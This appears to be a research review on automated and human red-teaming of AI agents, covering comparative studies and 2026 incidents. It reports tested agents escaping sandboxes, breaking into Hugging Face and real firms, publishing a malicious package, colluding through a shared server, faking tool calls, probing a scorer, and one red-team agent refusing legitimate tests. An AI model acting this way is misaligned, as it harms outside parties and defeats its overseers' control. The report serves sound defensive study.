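Automated search finds the weaknesses of the system it runs against, and if that system is a simulator, it may not match the real product. If a simulated bank lacks the real bank's confirmation page, the software will produce attacks that fail in practice. If the simulator leaves out a feature that an exploit needs, the software can't find that exploit. The second mistake is worse because a retest on the real product will expose a false success, but nothing will alert testers to an attack that the software never tried.

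T-MAP's sandbox lacked many of the permission checks and user confirmations found in real deployments, and the researchers warn that its success rates may not hold outside the sandbox. STAC also succeeded less often with real tools than in simulation, but the attacker had less information in the real-tool test, so the simulation explains only part of the drop.

Because the software keeps whatever the judge scores well, it tends to collect attacks that the judge has scored wrongly. Suppose ten attacks in 10,000 work, and the judge passes all ten along with 1% of the rest. Of the roughly 110 attacks it passes, about 100 will be false successes. If the software then builds new attacks from those 110, most of them will be variations on attacks that fooled the judge but didn't work.

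The risk may be greater when the same model produces the attacks and judges them, as GPT-4.1 did for most of STAC and DeepSeek-V3.2 did for T-MAP. T-MAP compared its judge with human annotators on 96 runs and found fairly strong agreement (rank correlation 0.83). Li and colleagues argue that using one model makes the scoring more consistent, but accept that human checks are still needed.

Checking the files, mailbox or network directly is more reliable than asking a model to read the transcript. However, someone first has to define the harm as a state that software can check, which is easy for a deleted file but difficult for a misleading summary.

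Sparse rewards are a particular problem for emergent chains because the early steps look worthless. In the earlier example, the office assistant added a meeting organiser to the address book, which made a stranger eligible to receive files. If the score measures only how close a document is to leaving the system, that step earns nothing, and the software may discard it, as a human tester might. Rewarding every new contact or permission would preserve the step, but it would also reward many useless changes.

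ChainFuzzer's filter for sensible tasks carries a similar risk. The paper gives the example of summarising a document and then creating a database index, a combination the filter would discard. The filter saves a lot of time and will usually be right. But a combination with no obvious purpose may be one the designers never considered, so a team could set aside a small part of its budget for chains the filter rejects.

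A search can also produce many versions of the same attack, a problem Zorz describes in automated red teaming. An archive helps only if its categories separate attacks that work differently. T-MAP acknowledges that software could fill most of its archive by presenting one tool sequence in different styles, so it also counts the different sequences. For someone repairing the system, it may be more useful to group successful attacks by the protection that would stop them, because one repair would stop fifty attacks that all depend on the same unrestricted sharing tool.

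Finally, software won't report a harm it has no way to score. The earlier tool that Liu and colleagues compared with AgentFuzz missed 25 of 35 known vulnerabilities, 16 of them because its list of dangerous operations contained only three functions. AgentFuzz had a longer list, but it too was limited to the kinds of flaw its designers had chosen.

A later fuzzer, AgentDoS, looked for requests that make an agent use up its computing resources. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* reports that it found 36 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 widely used agents. The method was similar to AgentFuzz's, but someone had chosen a different harm to look for. T-MAP and STAC are limited in a similar way, to eight kinds of harm and ten kinds of failure respectively.

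### What people still supply

Recent tools automate much of the setup as well as the search. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe a red-teaming agent built by their security firm, Dreadnode. An operator states a goal in ordinary language. The agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of transforming a prompt and 130 scoring methods, runs the attacks and writes up the findings.

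In Dreadnode's case study, one operator used the firm's agent to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, without writing any code. About 85% succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* notes that Llama Scout is a mid-size model from April 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest current systems. The operator was also trying to make a model produce harmful text, not to make a deployed agent misuse its tools. The study shows that software can run known attacks quickly, but it doesn't test whether the agent can discover exploit chains.

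People still had to supply the goals (68 in the case study) and decide the scope, including which system to attack and how aggressively.

The choice of attacking model also affects which tests are run. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the agent sometimes refused to set up legitimate tests because its underlying model treated them as harmful. Dreadnode therefore used the model Kimi 2.5 as both attacker and judge. If an operator doesn't notice such refusals, a report with no findings in a category could mean only that the agent never tested it.

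After the search, somebody has to sort the findings, because several hundred reported successes may include serious weaknesses, risks the owner is willing to accept and scoring errors. The right decision about each finding depends on where the system will run and what it can reach, information that may not be in the attack log. People also decide whom to tell before publishing. Dheekonda said he had not coordinated with Meta before publishing harmful outputs from Llama Scout.

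Dheekonda believes skilled people are still better than his agent at finding novel exploit chains and at attacking new kinds of systems with little attack history. He has no obvious reason to understate his own product's abilities, but Dreadnode has not formally compared the agent with expert testers. *The Attacker Moves Second* and the Crucible study compare human and automated attacks, but they examined other systems.

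People can make a search much more efficient by suggesting intermediate goals. A tester who suspects that getting a stranger into the office assistant's address book would be useful can ask the software to look for ways to do that. A separate search can start with the stranger already in the address book and look for harms that follow. In the five-step example, recognising that the second step was worth reaching reduced the average search from 100,000 tries to 1,100. The tester doesn't need to foresee the whole chain, though a bad guess will use up part of the budget.

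The software can then do the tedious work of trying different wordings, changing the order of steps, and repeating each run to see how often it succeeds. A tester could also read a sample of the runs that scored zero but changed a permission, a contact or a stored note, because the address-book step would have been among them.

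## Experiments that compare human and automated red teams

Several studies have compared human and automated red teams, with conflicting results. People did far better in a 2024 study of chatbots. Software did better on a public practice site in data up to March 2025, people did better in a competition later that year, and in July 2026 OpenAI reported that software did much better. The studies attacked different systems, gave people and software unequal budgets, and counted success in different units. Most tested single prompts rather than exploit chains.

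### Conversations against single messages

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, tested four defences meant to stop a chatbot from answering harmful requests. Their red teamers were experienced, and most had already tested at least three leading language models. Up to three of them independently tried each of 240 requests, with a limit of 30 minutes per person. Human reviewers and a language model then checked the successes.

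The researchers ran six automated attacks against three of the defences and counted a request as a success if any of the six worked. The automated attacks succeeded on 8.3%, 10.0% and 68.3% of the requests, depending on the defence, while human testers succeeded on 51.7%, 75.4% and 87.9%. Successful human attacks took between 13 and 17 minutes on average.

The human testers could hold a conversation with the model, but each automated attack had to work in a single message. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn, so this restriction may explain a large part of the gap. Some of the automated attacks had the advantage of access to the model's internal workings, and all of them cost far less than the human testers. Li, Han and colleagues warn against reading the results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that human red teaming is superior.

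One human tactic was a series of turns that each seemed harmless but added up to a harmful request. This resembles an exploit chain, though the chatbots had no tools and could only produce text. Automated attacks such as STAC have since used several turns too, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

### A crowd against one program

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, later published at USENIX Security 2026, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried to break 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates close to zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used both people and software, and an appendix compares the two on 29 scenarios.

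Each scenario combined a model, a defence and a simulated task, such as answering a question about a calendar. The attacker wrote text that the agent would come across during the task, trying to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action. The human attackers came from an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. After each submission, they could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls.

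The automated attacker was an evolutionary search. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, a second model rated the results from 1 to 10, and the search kept strong attempts of different kinds. It could query the target up to 800 times in each scenario.

The search broke 20 of the 29 scenarios (69%). The human participants broke all 29, but this counts a scenario as broken if any one of them broke it. A large crowd can reach 100% by this measure even if its members usually fail. If 200 people each have an independent 2% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. In one of the competition's challenges, only 0.2% of the submissions against GPT-5 Mini worked, but it still counts as a full success for the crowd.

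The software had only one run per scenario. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in three runs would be 97%. The gain would be smaller if a few scenarios are much harder for the software than others, but Nasr and colleagues expect repeated runs to help considerably because the results varied a lot between runs. More queries within a run would probably help less, since the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

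Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two people. This is fairer than comparing the search with the whole crowd, but it relies on three volunteers who put different amounts of effort into different scenarios. The researchers say the comparison would have been more reliable if everyone had been given the same number of attempts.

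The researchers also looked briefly at how the automated attacks worked, and noticed no completely new strategy. The software had rediscovered known tricks and fitted them to each target. The researchers did not test the software against defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside data, because the attacks were guaranteed to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. This supports ruling out attacks by design where the task allows it.

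### Users who chose to automate

Crucible is a free site where people practise attacking AI systems, mostly by getting a chatbot to reveal a hidden string. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of its challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. They report a success rate of 69.5% with automation and 47.6% without. All work at Dreadnode, which built Crucible and makes the automated red-teaming agent described earlier, so the firm has a commercial interest in the result.

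These percentages are based on pairs of one user and one challenge, and a pair counts as a success if the user ever solved the challenge. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded. Automation played a part in 347 of the 6,627 pairs, or 5.2%. The paper sometimes describes this figure as a share of users or of attacks, which makes it easy to misread.

Users chose whether to work by hand or to automate. The ones who wrote a script were probably more skilled than average and more determined to finish, while anyone who typed a few prompts and left counts as a manual failure. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions 8, so the comparison partly measures persistence.

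Mulla and colleagues' method of identifying automated sessions adds to the problem. They first labelled every session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and every session with ten or fewer as manual, then used a statistical classifier and language models to label less obvious cases. They acknowledge that they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated.

Automation still had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, so differences in which challenges the two groups chose do not fully explain the gap. However, many of the individual figures are based on only a handful of automated users. More than half of the 347 pairs also included manual sessions, and these mixed pairs succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for pairs that used automation alone. Users may have switched methods when a challenge proved difficult, so this difference does not show that human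 involvement lowered the success rate.

The examples in the paper suggest why both methods are useful. In one, software got a chatbot to reveal a protected database table on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up. In another, a person disguised a request for a secret as part of a game and succeeded on the twelfth attempt. Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for successful automated ones. But few people would write a program to solve a challenge they can finish by hand in two minutes, so self-selection partly explains the difference in speed.

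### An attacker trained for the job

The most recent of these comparisons used a much stronger automated attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) announced a model trained to write prompt injections. It learned by attacking a varied group of models that were learning to resist it at the same time. *GPT-Red* reports that this training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest runs of reinforcement learning after a model's initial training.

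OpenAI tested GPT-Red in an internal copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the public contest mentioned earlier, using scenarios unlike those in its training. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red teamers in 13%. OpenAI gave no counts for its earlier claims about its Atlas attacker, so this comparison is more informative.

The announcement does not state how many people took part, how long they worked or how many attempts they made per scenario. It also does not say whether a scenario counted as a human success if any participant broke it, as it did for Nasr and colleagues. That choice could greatly change the human result. The target was an older OpenAI model, and OpenAI both built the attacker and ran the comparison.

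Wallace and colleagues also found that GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, roughly matched the human red teamers when it wrote a single attack without trying it out. It did better when it could query the target repeatedly, and GPT-Red did far better than that. The software's advantage therefore seems to come from both its training and its ability to test an attack many times. Dylan Hunn, who helped create GPT-Red, described it as "very, very good at finding exactly what will work" in an interview quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026).

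OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a new class of prompt injection, in which planted text imitates the agent's reasoning so that the agent treats it as a conclusion it has already reached. These attacks worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. Nasr and colleagues had run a search a year earlier that produced nothing comparable.

However, GPT-Red's task leaves out much of the work of finding an exploit chain. During training, someone has already chosen the harmful goal and where the planted text will go, usually one tool response or a small set of files. GPT-Red looks for text that works there, without having to discover that a meeting invitation can put a stranger into the office assistant's address book or work out why that would be useful.

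OpenAI also used GPT-Red against a real vending machine run by an AI agent. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals. One was to make the agent order an item worth over $100 and then offer it for 50 cents. That goal required more than one action, but people had supplied it, and OpenAI reported no human attempt for comparison.

### Professionals on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) examines attacks on ordinary computer systems. Ten professionals and several AI agents attacked a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines in everyday use. Each professional received $2,000 and had up to ten hours of active work over four days.

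The researchers also built their own attacker, ARTEMIS, in which one model directs others that can investigate several machines at once. A separate component checks each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. They ran it for 16 hours but counted only the first ten hours. They scored each finding by how hard it was to discover and exploit, and by how much damage it could cause.

The best version of ARTEMIS used models from three companies and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its 11 findings were valid. A cheaper version, which used only GPT-5, came seventh, with six valid findings out of 11. Eight of the professionals submitted no invalid findings. The ranking doesn't depend heavily on the scoring formula, since the best version of ARTEMIS would have come second on severity alone and third on either difficulty or the number of valid findings.

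The version that placed second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the average American penetration tester's salary. The version that placed seventh cost $18 an hour, but the paper's summary reports that price alongside the second-place result. At these rates, ten hours of work cost about $66 per valid finding for the better version and $30 for the cheaper one. The top-ranked professional found 13 vulnerabilities, which would come to $46 each at $60 an hour. These figures exclude the cost of the researcher who watched the agents throughout and the time needed to reject false reports.

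The professionals and ARTEMIS each missed things that the other found. Eight of the professionals found they could take control of Windows machines through a remote-access page. ARTEMIS had trouble with the graphical interface, reported some minor faults in the same product and moved on. It also reported failed logins as successful because it misread the server's response. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server, but none of the professionals did, because modern browsers would not open its page. ARTEMIS could bypass this restriction because it worked from the command line.

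The difference most relevant to exploit chains is that the best professionals were more likely to use a vulnerability to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to submit it straight away. Several professionals used passwords from one machine to gain more access elsewhere. But ARTEMIS was better at following several leads at once. One professional noted a vulnerable server and never returned to it, whereas ARTEMIS would normally have sent a sub-agent to investigate.

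The researchers then gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities that people had found but it had missed. The hints came in several levels of detail, and it found each vulnerability with at least one of them. They conclude that it mainly struggled to recognise what to look for, not to carry out the attack. This fits the idea that a person can make an automated search much more efficient by suggesting an intermediate goal.

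The conditions were realistic in many ways, but the university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. Ten hours is short for a penetration test, which usually lasts one to two weeks. A longer test might have helped the professionals, who kept submitting findings throughout their allotted time. Ten people are also too few for a reliable statistical comparison.

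### Completing paths that people designed

Hacking competitions involve longer exploit chains and many more human opponents. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) reports on PentestGPT v2, an automated attacker that competed in a season of Hack The Box from May to August 2025. Running on Claude Opus 4.1, it broke into 10 of 13 new machines and finished in the top 100 of 8,036 active participants. It completed all eight easy and medium machines and two of the three hard ones, but neither of the two most difficult.

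The organisers had not released solutions, so the software had to find each route itself. However, the people who built the machines had put a route there and made sure that somebody could complete it. A red team examining a real product doesn't know that a route exists, and may spend days on a combination that leads nowhere. The ranking also compares one system with thousands of people who may have spent very different amounts of time on the season.

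UK AISI has tested a longer path, a 32-step attack across a simulated network. In results from April and May 2026, AI models completed it from start to finish. This is good evidence that software can now carry out long chains, because the attacker has to keep track of what it has gained and recover from mistakes. But people designed that path too, and a model could become very good at such exercises without being able to find a chain that a system's designers never imagined.

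### Why the results seem to conflict

The table gives the main results and the unit counted in each study. For the 2024 study, it covers only the three defences that the researchers tested with both people and software.

| Study | Human side | Automated side | Unit | People | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Han and colleagues | Up to three people per request | Six attacks, combined | Requests broken | 52–88% | 8–68% |
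| Mulla and colleagues | Users working by hand | Users with some automation | User-challenge pairs solved | 47.6% | 69.5% |
| Nasr and colleagues | All competitors, combined | One search run | Scenarios broken | 100% | 69% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Best individual | One search run | Scenarios broken | 75% | 69% |
| OpenAI | Human red teamers | GPT-Red | Scenarios broken | 13% | 84% |
| Lin and colleagues | Ten professionals | Best version of ARTEMIS | Valid vulnerabilities | 3–13 each, 49 combined | 9 |

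The studies by Nasr and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues conflict less when their results are counted the same way. The first appears to show people beating software, and the second appears to show software beating nearly everyone. If each person is counted separately, software came second in both, behind one of three people in the first study and one of ten in the second. If the people's results are combined, people were far ahead in both, with 29 scenarios to software's 20 in the first and 49 vulnerabilities to nine in the second.

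Combining results favours people partly because it adds up their labour. Lin's ten professionals had up to 100 hours between them, while ARTEMIS had ten. Combining also benefits from their differences, since most of the vulnerabilities were each found by only one or two people. Several automated runs might differ similarly, especially if they used different models, but Lin and colleagues ran each version of ARTEMIS only once. The choice of rule should depend on the decision. A company that can afford one tester needs to know how a typical individual performs, whereas one preparing for thousands of attackers should care more about what a crowd can find.

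Unequal budgets are hard to correct because a person may think for ten minutes before making one attempt, while a program makes hundreds. Allowing the same number of attempts would favour people, and allowing the same number of hours would usually favour software. Money is a better common measure, but the total depends on whether it includes the cost of developing the attacker. GPT-Red, for example, might be cheap to run on one more scenario but extremely expensive to train.

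The labels "human" and "automated" are also misleading, because skilled people use software. All ten professionals in Lin's study ran automated scans, and the best of them checked the results carefully by hand. A fair comparison would include mixed teams as a separate group. Those teams won't necessarily do best, though. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that poor prompting and gaps in people's own knowledge often limited how well they worked with AI.

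Nasr's search and ARTEMIS both ran on models from 2025, and stronger ones have since appeared, so their results probably understate what automated attackers can do now. They may also understate what people can do with current tools. OpenAI reported a larger advantage for software, which could reflect real progress, the way OpenAI counted human successes, or both.

Only the network studies involve attacks that move from one machine or privilege to another, and their targets were not AI agents. The studies that attacked agents mostly tested whether one piece of planted text could cause a chosen action. None of the studies compared people and software at finding emergent chains in an agent, so a team can't use these percentages to decide which would be better at it.

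### An experiment on emergent chains

A direct test would need targets in which multi-step exploits could occur. Researchers could build ten office assistants with different tools, permissions and defences, each in a closed environment where messages are delivered and files can change. A separate group would test every component alone and record its verdict on each, so that the researchers could later tell which exploits arose only when components were combined.

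The researchers would recruit qualified testers and randomly assign them to use either ordinary security tools alone or those tools plus an AI attacker. In a third group, automated attackers would work without human help after the start. Every group would receive the same design documents, access and view of the agent's reasoning. Each engagement would have a fixed spending limit, and the researchers would publish the hours, attempts and computing power it used.

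Before anyone interacted with the systems, each human team and a language model would also take the foresight test proposed earlier, with a limit of perhaps 20 predicted chains. The results would show whether people who predict exploits well are also good at finding them.

The researchers should not rely on chains they planted, since these would only test whether others can find what the researchers already foresaw. But without planted chains, they would have no complete list of correct answers. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the security firm Ethiack, offer a partial solution for automated penetration testing in *From Controlled to the Wild*. Their method uses a language model to match findings to a list of known vulnerabilities, keeps that list up to date, and adds up what a system finds over repeated runs. The same approach could combine the findings of all three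 groups into one growing list, with people checking the doubtful matches.

Each team or run should be scored by the number of different exploit chains it finds that work again on a fresh copy of the system. *AutoPI* (2026) similarly argues that a red-teaming method for prompt injection should be judged by how many distinct techniques it can make work, as well as by its success rate. The results should show what one human team or automated run finds, and what three or ten find together, so that readers don't have to compare many human testers with a single program.

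The experiment would need to be larger than Lin's. Suppose one group finds an emergent chain in 40% of its engagements and another does so in 60%. Detecting that difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 95 independent engagements in each group. If each engagement involved one professional for ten hours, at the $2,000 Lin and colleagues paid, a human group would cost about $190,000, not counting building the systems and judging the results. Using the same people on several systems would save on recruitment, but their results would no longer be independent, so the study would need more engagements.

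## Tested agents that took paths their testers had not planned

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By the end of August, Anthropic and UK AISI had disclosed that agents in their tests had also acted against real people or organisations. The agents were trying to complete computer security exercises and went beyond the systems their testers meant them to attack. A routine check would have revealed some of the failures, while others depended on software flaws that nobody knew about.

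### An internet connection that nobody had tested

Anthropic ran some of its exercises with Irregular, an outside company that builds security tests for AI models. In each exercise, Claude had to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

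OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 past runs. It found six in which Claude had used basic techniques to get into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had not known about these intrusions, the earliest of which dated from April, and neither had the two organisations it managed to reach.

Four of the six runs involved a fictional company that shared its name with a real web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, so it attacked the real one. It accessed a database containing several hundred rows of production data, and continued after recognising that the system was real. In another run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

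In the remaining run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, expecting a fictional company to install it. It reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the year on the systems was 2026. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour. One belonged to a security firm that automatically scans new packages, and the model used the firm's credentials to get further into its infrastructure.

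The testers had written the assumption that failed into the prompt, but they had not checked it. Trying to open an outside website from the test machine would have exposed the mistake, without anyone having to predict what an agent would do with the connection. Anthropic accepts that checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring the runs live could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

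The path to the security firm would have been much harder to predict, since even Claude did not know the firm existed. But the testers did not need to predict it, because closing the connection would have kept the package from reaching the public registry or anyone who used it.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began. It promised continuous monitoring of test transcripts and stricter checks on outside evaluators. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an incident database, also lists a temporary halt in training. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description is fair for the open connection, but less fair for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 identified the target as real and continued.

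### Internet access left on deliberately

In late July, UK AISI was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

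In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are not independent evidence of how often this happens.

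The institute assumed that agents would use the internet to fetch tools, not to act against people. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had therefore considered the general danger but did not anticipate behaviour this severe.

The instructions were also incomplete. OpenAI's account of the tests says the prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that the exercise had no solution within the rules. Agents also went out of bounds in runs with correct instructions, so faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation. The institute's technical report, which Willison quotes, says it is uncertain how far the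 model recognised that it was acting against real people.

A checklist could have caught the faulty prompt and the missing rules, but it would not have flagged the internet connection as a fault, because it was working as intended. A rule to review the list of accepted risks again for every new model would have been more useful.

UK AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. The institute now requires a specific justification for internet access. It is also adding finer network controls, which it already used in all its other evaluations, as well as live monitoring and checks that the intended solution works.

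### Unknown flaws in a shared server

In OpenAI's more complicated case, agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that ask an agent to turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. To measure the agents' full ability, OpenAI ran them without its usual cyber safeguards, in isolated environments called sandboxes. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the agents could get the software packages they needed through an internal server. OpenAI's design relied on this server not becoming a way out of the sandboxes, and on agents in different sandboxes working separately.

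Both assumptions were wrong. The agents left each other messages on the server and used previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. They got into Hugging Face by using login credentials that other people had exposed online and by exploiting flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they gained administrator-level access to part of its production infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

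OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, warns that agents can combine weaknesses, credentials and permissions into paths "that may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately", which is close to the definition of an emergent exploit chain. The first message board, for example, relied on a login to the package server that OpenAI had given many agents so they could install software. The login also let them leave files for one another, so they needed no vulnerability.

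Although the flaws were unknown, OpenAI had plenty of warning that agents might use the server to get out:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet through the server and failed |
| 26 May | Agents succeeded; around this time, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop |
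| 5 July | After the server failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it |
| 6 July | OpenAI brought a rebuilt server online, with the shared login removed and the known flaw blocked |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again, less than 48 hours after the rebuild |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals that the company missed or failed to act on. By 26 May, agents had already got out through the server, so no one at OpenAI needed to predict that they could. But in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating, so they could make little use of what another team had seen.

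The July repair dealt with the known flaw but left the server within the agents' reach, so they could look for another. An ordinary checklist would not have found that second flaw either, but testers could have used one to check which services the sandboxes could reach and what those services could reach in turn. The package server connected to both the sandboxes and the outside world, so an attack graph that assumed any reachable service might be compromised would have shown a route to the internet without anyone having to identify the flaw.

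### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

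Many of these agents had tasks that could not be solved. OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the secret strings that served as proof of success. They held back because they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the strings.

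METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. They were trying to get around a check that did not exist, so the strings they already had would have passed. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. Agents did ask one another for solutions early on, but METR's explanation better accounts for why they continued once they could generate the strings themselves.

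METR's evidence is unusually detailed, though it has limits. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read them. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had faked, all apparently on a small scale. OpenAI set the investigation's dates, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

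This motive would have been very difficult to predict because no criminal would have it. A tester would have had to foresee that agents in an exercise with faulty tasks would misunderstand how OpenAI marked it, and that hundreds of them would break into another company to find out. No published account mentions anyone writing down such a path beforehand.

Training had made part of this behaviour more likely. OpenAI found earlier cases in which agents had earned rewards for solving tasks by using access they were not supposed to have. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more frequent during one of the training runs for the main model involved. A team that reviewed only the sandbox's design would have missed this, because the sandbox had not changed.

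### Changes to isolation and tests of a newer model

OpenAI removed the package server from these test environments. It now prohibits high-risk tests from reaching the internet directly or through another service, and puts two independent layers of network control around them. The new design assumes that attackers may compromise any single workload, service or machine. OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity behind a serious alert if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule would probably have stopped the run that triggered the alert on 27 June.

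OpenAI has also changed its threat model. In its account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, it treats unauthorised action by the model as a separate danger from criminal misuse, with its own safeguards.

OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI expanded the system after studying this incident, so this result is only weak evidence that it would catch a different one. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's written reasoning is shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, which gives monitors less to examine. Network isolation does not have this limitation because it does not rely on what a model writes.

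Two later tests of Astra gave different results. OpenAI based one on the Hugging Face incident, to measure whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its assigned scope. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports rates of 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards and 0.0% for Astra. OpenAI also says that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to get around controls in realistic browsing and office tasks.

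In the other test, which UK AISI ran, Astra went out of scope in a minority of cases even when the task stated the limits explicitly, according to Futurum Group. Its actions included simulated supply-chain attacks, which are attacks through software that others rely on. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that in independent evaluations described in OpenAI's system card, Astra created fake identities and sometimes asked for permission, then carried on without receiving it.

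Both results can be right, because the tests offered different opportunities to misbehave. But the 0.0% should not reassure anyone about paths unlike the one OpenAI used to build its test. A 0.0% from UK AISI would have had the same limit, because the simulated attacks closely resemble what its own agents did in July.

### Foreseen in kind, or obvious only afterwards

The testers had arguably foreseen this kind of event and failed to predict only the path the agents took. OpenAI's network controls existed to stop unauthorised outgoing connections. Anthropic's exercises were supposed to have no connection, and UK AISI had weighed the risk of allowing one. The tendency behind the behaviour was also familiar, since OpenAI published research a decade ago on AI systems earning rewards in unintended ways.

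Hindsight may make this case look stronger than it is. Nobody could work out where to look from a prediction as broad as "an agent gets out and causes damage". Anthropic's six runs were about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed, and the reviewers already knew what they were looking for. OpenAI's warning signs are easy to follow in a timeline that contains only the relevant ones. Its report does not give the number of similar alerts that staff investigated and correctly dismissed in those weeks, so it is hard to judge how unreasonable their advice of 27 June was at the time.

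The testers had a better excuse for missing the details of a path than for leaving a boundary untested. Anthropic could have checked whether its test machines were online without imagining a malicious package. At OpenAI, agents had escaped through the package server six weeks before they did so again in July. The testers' main mistake seems to have been underestimating how far current models would go. UK AISI says this directly about the risk it accepted, and OpenAI says that its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time.

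Most of this evidence comes from organisations explaining their own failures after the fact. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations that also examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, which METR's work on the Hugging Face attack did not cover. Investigators would also learn more about what staff had foreseen from the risk assessments they wrote before each test, particularly the risks they had listed and decided to accept.

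## Estimating what a red team has not found

The number of real weaknesses a red team finds is the minimum number the system could have had. If the team finds 80, the true number could be 85 or 2,000. The number found also depends on effort, so a team that finds half as many as last year may have tested a safer system or may have had less time. Statisticians can estimate how many remain, but besides the total they need to know how the team searched and how often its testers found the same weakness twice.

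### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

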